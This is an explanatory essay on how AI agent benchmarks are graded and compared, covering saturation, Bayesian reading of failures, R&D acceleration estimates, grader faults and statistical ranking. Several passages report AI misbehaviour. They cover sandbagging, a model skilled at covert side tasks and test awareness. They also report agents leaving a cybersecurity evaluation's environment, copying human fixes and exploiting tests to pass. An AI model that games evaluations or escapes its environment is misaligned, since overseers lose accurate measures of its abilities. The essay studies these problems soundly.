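Readers need results from the same test to follow a danger from one release to the next. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues examined 57 system cards for the flagship models of seven developers, published from 2024 to 2026. Only about a third of the agent results in a card were comparable with those for the same developer's previous flagship. They counted two results as comparable only if both came from the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness.

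The requirement is strict, but earlier results show why it is needed. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44.5% on version 4.0. If one card had reported an older model's score on version 2.1 and the next had reported a better model's score on version 4.0, the better model would have seemed much less capable.

Developers have good reasons to change tests. The last flagship card to report SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the ten best agents solved 76–80% of its tasks and contamination was a known problem. Developers can still compare a new model with the previous one by running both on the new test. Tracking progress over more generations requires some tests that stay fixed for years, or an index that links old tests to new ones. Anthropic's card includes a trend in general ability for this reason.

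### From a score to a risk

A pass is good evidence that the model has the ability being tested, unless the pass was unearned. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor harness, too few tokens, or a reason not to try.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Let A mean that the model has a dangerous ability, and let P(A) be the probability that assessors gave this before the test. After a failure, the probability is

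P(A | fail) = P(fail | A) × P(A) / [P(fail | A) × P(A) + P(fail | not A) × (1 − P(A))].

Suppose the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, P(A), is 20%, and a model without the ability always fails the test. If the evaluators equip the agent well, a model with the ability might fail only 10% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If the evaluators use a bad harness and a small budget, a model with the ability might fail 70% of the time, and a failure lowers the probability only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%.

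Evaluators can remove some causes of failure that don't reflect a lack of ability. They can try several harnesses and raise the token budget until the score stops improving. On the UK institute's networks, the score was still improving. They can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and so doesn't fail just because it refuses the task.

It is harder to rule out *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately underperforms. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best the company had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected. Models also increasingly identify their situation as a possible test, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that this may be more common than it believes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment of a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to learn how it was scored.

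Saturation causes the opposite problem. Suppose a test has become so easy that all dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass it. If the assessors again start from a 20% probability of danger, a pass raises it only to 0.2/0.92, or 22%, so they learn almost nothing from the result.

Anthropic had this problem with the simulated influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with the company's second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but a test is a weak safeguard if the developer can set aside a high score. If a suite can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, the developer needs a harder test or other evidence before it can call the risk low.

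### Surveys and internal use

By the end of 2025, tests of AI research had largely become too easy to show the limits of frontier models. A LessWrong post by wunan about the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 quotes Hjalmar Wijk's observation that all of the card's tests of AI research were close to saturation. The card also reported a survey in which heavy users of the model estimated how much more productive it made them, with a median answer of twofold and an average of more than threefold. Wijk concluded that this did very little to rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research, though he suspected that the users' estimates were too high.

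A 2025 experiment by METR supports that suspicion. Experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. In May, METR (2026) raised similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the number of people surveyed and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and found that the survey provided little information about the overall risk.

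Records of internal use don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Results on the company's own tasks are closer to an agent benchmark. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another internal test measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

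By August, AI had made Anthropic's internal research significantly faster, but the company did not believe AI had doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on data about released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

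If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have sped up progress about 1.7-fold, which is consistent with Anthropic's view in August that the speedup was less than twofold. But the estimate is very uncertain, because the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when the team included models from other companies. The estimate also rests mostly on tasks with clear answers, so it still has the limits of benchmarks, even though the team added interviews and surveys.

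Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Assessors with the same private evidence can still disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is supposed to come well before the danger. Mowshowitz also relies on METR's work when he objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold.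 He points out that METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9-fold only days earlier.

OpenAI published results in the same month from testing agents on its own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in TechRadar that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. Tasks from a company's real work are better evidence of how well agents do research there than a public benchmark is, but only the company can choose and grade them.

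Even these scores don't directly measure how much agents speed up research. Suppose agents did 46% of all the work instantly and people did the remaining 54% at their old speed. Research would then be about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). Time spent reviewing the agents' work and redoing their failures would lower this figure. It could also be higher, because agents can run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Some OpenAI researchers now use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, which suggests that they find the extra work valuable, but this spending doesn't show how much sooner the next model will be ready.

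## Grading errors and the limits of a pass/fail mark

Companies and governments use agent tests to judge new models, so a grading error can affect those judgments as well as leaderboard rankings. For each of the main benchmarks described so far, the table lists what the grader checks and the most important known problem.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Grader | Mark | Main known problem |
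|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | A short answer | Answer key | Pass/fail | A remembered answer counts as a found one |
| SWE-bench Verified | A patch | Hidden tests | Pass/fail | Tests reject valid patches and accept wrong ones |
| SWE-bench Pro | A patch | Hidden tests | Pass/fail | Agents copied the human fix |
| FrontierCode | A patch | Tests and a model, with a rubric | Graded, but zero for a missed blocker | One maintainer's opinion decides |
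| WebArena | An answer or a site's final state | Program, sometimes a model | Pass/fail | Text matching accepts padded answers and rejects some correct ones |
| OSWorld | Part of a computer's final state | Program | Pass/fail | Some valid solutions fail |
| OSWorld 2.0 | About 27 checkpoints per task | Programs and a model | Both | Agents can bypass the visible interface |
| τ-bench | The database and required facts | Program | Pass/fail | An idle agent passes refusal tasks |
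| Terminal-Bench | The agent's files and programs | Tests | Pass/fail | Memory and time limits change scores |
| METR's suite | The result of each task | Program | Pass/fail, converted into a time | Human times are rough |
| PaperBench | Code and results | Model with a rubric | Graded | The model misjudges about 17% of criteria |
| GDPval | A finished product | Experts | Win, tie or loss | Experts often disagree |
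| Remote Labor Index | A finished project | People | Pass/fail | Short reviews can miss subtle faults |
| sudo L7 | Code, trajectory and report | Model with a rubric | Pass/fail | One wrong verdict can fail an attempt |
| Cybench | A secret string | Program | Pass/fail | A copied solution passes |

Most of these benchmarks grade an attempt only as a pass or a fail. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took tasks from 18 benchmarks for their study of how agents manage time, and 11 of them had a pass/fail rule.

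According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), the medical benchmark MedAgentBench grades a change by the request the agent sent, so it could pass a change that didn't take effect. WebArena, OSWorld and τ²-bench instead check the state an agent leaves behind.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of 43 yes-or-no items, to make task validity and outcome validity easier to check. Ten items are about the task, such as whether every attempt starts from a clean environment and whether the agent has no access to the answers. Twenty are about the grader, and which of these apply depends on the grading method. For example, a grader that searches for a phrase should not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. The other 13 are about what the benchmark's developers report.

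Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten public benchmarks that leading developers had used or that had won research awards. Seven failed at least one item on task validity, and seven failed at least one on outcome validity. Five failed on both: WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs), KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) and BIRD (database queries). Only Cybench passed every item of both kinds.

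These counts don't show how serious the faults are. MLE-bench, built on machine-learning competitions, counts as a failure of task validity only because its prompt doesn't give the versions of tools such as Python. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could alter the tests that graded it and score 100% without completing any task. The audit showed this was possible but did not report that any model had done it.

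All ten benchmarks had gaps in their reporting. At least eight gave no measure of statistical significance, and only GAIA reported the score of a trivial agent, a search engine. Testing a trivial agent on τ-bench would have exposed its problem with idle agents.

Zhu and colleagues use BIRD to show how a benchmark could report its own errors. A check of 500 BIRD tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. If a share e of the grader's verdicts is wrong, and passes and failures are equally likely to be wrong, an agent with a measured score of p has an expected true score of

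e + (1 − 2e) × p.

This lowers the leading entry's score from a measured 74.9% to an estimated 69.1%. After also allowing for sampling error, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the entry could rank anywhere from first to thirteenth. But passes and failures are probably not equally likely to be wrong. An agent that writes a correct query will usually fail against a wrong reference, so many of the errors may be correct answers marked as failures, and the leader's true score could be above 74.9%.

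### KernelBench and CVE-Bench

A GPU kernel is a small program that does one calculation on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a model writes kernels that should give the same results as reference code from the PyTorch library and run faster. The grader runs the kernel and the reference code on the same random numbers and compares the outputs. According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), the grader uses five random inputs, all of the same shape, so a kernel that fails on larger or smaller inputs can still pass.

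Random test inputs can also fail to expose an incorrect kernel. Some KernelBench tasks include a calculation such as relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 from x and replaces any negative result with 0. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0 will pass. In another case, the grader accepted a kernel that reads memory it never filled when the input is small compared with the number of parallel threads.

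To measure how many wrong kernels passed, Zhu and colleagues sampled three kernels for each of the simplest tasks. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each flaw, checked the tests by hand, and ran them on all the kernels from an earlier project. The original tests had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. Because all the kernels came from one project, the error could be larger or smaller for other models.

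*Measuring the Checker* (2026) found similar weaknesses in the official KernelBench check, which missed 16.9% of kernels with known faults. It missed 8.7% of simple arithmetic errors but 78.6% of errors in numerical precision. The same paper describes KernelBench-Verified, which has a stricter tolerance and four hidden kinds of input. Under this version, the reported speed fell from 1.43 to 0.88 times that of the reference code.

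CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications that have real security holes. Zhu led both the checklist project and the team that built CVE-Bench, and that team used the checklist to find and repair two faults in the benchmark.

One fault affected attacks in which the agent tells a database to pause if a condition is true, and learns about the data from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command, but the command can appear there without running, so an agent could pass without a working attack. This inflated performance by 32.5 percentage points. The other fault affected attacks that should make the application contact a forbidden server. The grader only checked whether anything had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly, since they were on the same internal network. The researchers noticed the problem when agents kept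 passing in trial runs, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by about 10 points.

Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 points, and that cybersecurity experts confirmed this. This total is close to the effect of the first fault alone, so the figures for the two faults apparently can't be added together. In both cases, the grader checked for a sign that usually accompanies a successful attack, but not for the attack's effect.

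Checking the full effect can take much more work. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) shows this with programming tasks from multiplayer games. If an agent adds a health bar, a test on the game's server can confirm that a hit lowers a player's health, but only a test with a second, connected player can confirm that other players see the change. Of 1,210 submissions, 64 passed every test within a single copy of the game world but failed a test on a connected player's copy. Without the multiplayer tests, the average score would have been about 5 points higher.

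Language models can now do some of this auditing. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) spent less than $15 to have models compare the instructions, reference solutions and graders of 50 bioinformatics tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system that needs only a benchmark's name and web address. Audits this cheap are practical before every release, though a person still has to confirm the faults they report.

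### What benchmark papers leave out

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) spent an afternoon with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points, and still couldn't tell which score to cite. This led to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, which scores eight papers on agent benchmarks and four on static ones for how fully they disclose the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. Each item gets 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

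The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers with 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or identified the exact software image in which the agents worked.

The agent papers score lower because of the items on benchmark version, cost and reasons for failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness item, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, also contributes, but leaving it out of their table would lower the agent average slightly, to 0.36.

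This was a small pilot study in which one person scored each paper once. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor used only the abstract and the code documentation. A low score doesn't mean the experiments were bad. Some later projects disclose more, and both the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and OSWorld 2.0 report costs.

### The case for pass or fail

A pass/fail mark leaves little room for argument about how many points an attempt deserves. It also fits tasks where partial work has no value. If an agent cancels a customer's Tuesday flight but never books the Thursday replacement, the customer is worse off, and half credit would be misleading. Both pass^k and METR's time horizon need a yes-or-no result for each attempt.

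Partial credit can depend more on the judge than a pass/fail mark does. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, graded the same attempts with two model judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. On tasks with several turns of conversation, Claude Opus had the highest rate of full passes under both judges. On partial credit, Claude Opus led under OpenAI's judge, but Gemini led under Anthropic's, by 0.571 to 0.566. The evidence is weak, since none of the differences between models on these tasks was statistically clear.

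A pass/fail mark gives a near miss and a complete failure the same zero, as with OSWorld 2.0's long tasks. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, failed attempts passed an average of 52% to 66% of their test cases, depending on the agent. The strongest model's failures were typically near misses, while weaker models left more of the work undone.

Partial credit can also separate models that rarely pass. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, four models got full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their attempts. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three. To stop an agent from collecting points for a useless change, the benchmark caps the score, for example at 60%, if an attempt lacks an essential property. An attempt scores zero if it breaks the project's existing tests. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark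 of command-line work, reports both pass/fail and partial-credit scores, as OSWorld 2.0 does.

### When two scores are too close to rank

Even with a perfect grader, small differences in pass rates may be due to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the standard error is

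SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n),

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For an agent that solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 percentage points, and the interval is ±3.5 points. The agent's pass rate over all tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%.

The true uncertainty can be larger when tasks come in groups, as in SWE-bench, where many come from the same project. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the groups made the standard error three times as large. Running each task more than once reduces the uncertainty. If the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two attempts per task reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because chance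 still affects which tasks are in the benchmark.

Suppose two agents with scores near 80% each take a separate test of 500 tasks. The margin of error for the difference between them is 1.96 × √2 × 1.79, or about 5 points. If they attempt the same tasks, a paired comparison is more precise, because neither agent gains an advantage from getting easier tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first agent solves, and c the number that only the second solves. The difference is statistically significant if, roughly,

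|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

If the agents disagree on 54 of the 500 tasks, the gap has to be more than 14.4 tasks, or 2.9 points.

The leading agents on SWE-bench Verified are closer than that. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared each of the top 30 entries with the next one down and found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The median gap was one task. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks could distinguish any of them. The method can detect differences that are large enough, since it separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs on the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%.

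Removing the tasks on which the leading agents all get the same result would make their scores look further apart without adding evidence. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 agents' results differed, the spread of the top 30 grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighboring pair differed significantly. Adding more tasks of the same kind would be impractical, because it would take about 26,000 tasks to separate a typical pair of leaders. About 900 would be enough if the two agents' results differed on the same share of tasks but one agent passed 60% of those tasks.

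In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues sort agents into groups, starting a new group whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three groups. Two years later, the top ten were within 3.6 points of each other and formed one group. The top ten on Terminal-Bench 2.0 also formed one group.

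The number of groups is uncertain. When Dong and colleagues repeatedly redrew the SWE-bench tasks at random, the top ten split into two groups 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues used a less conservative test and put only eight agents in the leading group. When two agents are statistically tied, one may still be better, but the results don't show which.

### What stronger tests change

Wrong verdicts add further error to these close scores. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first looked for code that the human fix affects but the tests never run, and had a language model write tests for it. A model then wrote subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and the researchers added tests to catch them. They also loosened new tests that rejected valid alternative fixes.

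The new tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth. The tests that UTBoost added in 2025 lowered the same agent's score by only one point.

One group of rejected patches shows why the exact figure is debatable. They were written for a Django issue about a new way to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. These 25 patches passed the original test, which uses a text password, but they fail if the password is stored as a number because, unlike the human fix, they don't convert it to text. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong. A more lenient reviewer might object that their summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. If the strengthened tests include requirements like this that an agent couldn't reasonably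 infer, 19.8% is too high.

Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the method found weak tests about as often as on SWE-bench Verified, even though the best agent in the study solved only 45.9% of the Pro tasks.

Dong and colleagues compared these errors with the gaps between agents on the leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes (range 10.8% to 23.2%). The ranking would stay the same if every agent lost the same share, but the share varied by about 2 points more than chance would explain, while neighboring agents were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

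Better tests help identify the strongest agents. After the correction, the leading group among the top 30 shrank from 23 agents to five. But better tests don't settle the order of agents ranked next to each other. The correction reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs that had not been exactly tied, and deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many.

### Credit above the pass mark

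A pass gives the same credit to an agent that barely meets the requirement and one that far exceeds it. This matters for tasks such as speeding up a program, where there is always room to improve. *ALE-Bench* (2025) consists of 40 such tasks from programming contests on the Japanese site AtCoder. The contests lasted from four hours to about two weeks, and they rank programs by the quality of their solutions because perfect solutions are usually out of reach.

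Dong and colleagues scored the same ALE-Bench runs in several ways. Contest scores separated the top ten models into three groups. A pass/fail mark, with a pass for matching the median human contestant, put all ten in one group, and five models passed 39 of the 40 tasks. Giving partial credit to runs below the median still left one group, because it did not distinguish among the runs above the median, which made up almost half of the total.

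Raising the pass mark mostly changes which models the test can distinguish. When the pass mark was set at the contest winner's result, the top ten recent models split into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every task.

Dong and colleagues propose a graded score instead. Let J be the quantity the task measures, with higher values being better. J_base is a weak baseline and J_ref is a strong human or expert result. If the work passes a basic check of correctness, its score is

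s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base),

with any negative value raised to 0 and any value above 3 lowered to 3. Work that fails the check gets 0. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and better work scores more than 1.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a database query that takes 80 seconds, and an expert's version takes 20. A lower runtime is better, so J is 1 divided by the runtime, and J/J_base is 80 seconds divided by the new runtime. The expert's ratio is 4.

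| Agent's runtime | J / J_base | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 0.8 | log 0.8 / log 4 = −0.16 | 0 |
| 40 s | 2 | log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 s | 4 | log 4 / log 4 = 1 | 1 |
| 10 s | 8 | log 8 / log 4 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 s | 80 | log 80 / log 4 = 3.16 | 3 |

A pass mark of 20 seconds would treat the last three results as equal.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement, so it can use only the ratio x = J/J_base. Successive improvements should also add up, so that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. In the example, every halving of the runtime adds 0.5, whether from 80 seconds to 40 or from 20 to 10.

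A linear score would let a few tasks dominate the average. The one-second query would get (1 − 1/80) / (1/20 − 1/80), or about 26 points. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks accounted for 79% of the linear score but only 11% of the logarithmic one. The upper limit of 3 keeps weak references from inflating the score. In SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for speeding up real software, one expert solution is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, an agent that doubled the original speed would score about 693 on that task.

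### Terminal-Bench with the measurements kept

Some pass/fail tests measure a useful quantity but discard it. Dong and colleagues found 18 such tasks among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the grader times a database query but reports only whether it was fast enough. They reran 13 of the 18 tasks with four models, giving each model three attempts per task, and changed the tests only to print the measurement. The 156 runs cost about $115.

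Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass rate, ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex, but the three tied models differed widely in measured performance. When the task was to speed up a financial calculation, all their attempts passed, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9-fold, while the other two models' was 1.3-fold, about the same as the reference solution's. When the task was to recover a machine-learning model, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, almost a 40-fold difference.

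The measurements were less useful for ranking the models overall. They separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass rate separated three. The additional pair was Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the difference between them disappeared when Dong and colleagues looked only at passing attempts. With three attempts per task, the results are better evidence about individual tasks than about which model is best. The measurements were also useful for auditing, because two attempts that GPT-5.3 Codex had passed by exploiting the test stood out.

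Agents with tied scores can also differ in cost. Among the six of the top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with recorded token counts, the median number of tokens per attempt varied 7.3-fold. Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately, because a score combining cost and quality would mostly rank agents by price.

### Where graded scores don't help

Giving extra credit for beating the reference is useful only if many runs beat it and the pass mark no longer separates the best models. Dong and colleagues tested this on five sets of results, including results from AlgoTune, a benchmark on speeding up numerical programs.

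| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups in the top ten by pass/fail | Groups by graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |
| METR's suite | 3.7% | 3 | – |

On SWE-fficiency, the pass mark already separated the models, and the graded score added nothing. On MLE-bench, the graded score did slightly worse than the pass mark because a few extreme competition results made the averages noisier. METR's published results stop at the reference, so Dong and colleagues couldn't calculate a graded score for them. The clearest benefit comes from one benchmark, ALE-Bench, and the release dates used to compare its older and newer models are partly estimates.

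Many tasks also have no quantity to measure. Dong and colleagues found no task with one in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, though samples this small could miss a type of task that makes up 10–15% of a benchmark. A developer could sometimes redesign a task around a number, as SWE-fficiency does by asking for faster code instead of a bug fix, but that tests a different skill. The formula can't replace GDPval's expert judges, because no single number measures the quality of a report or a slide deck.
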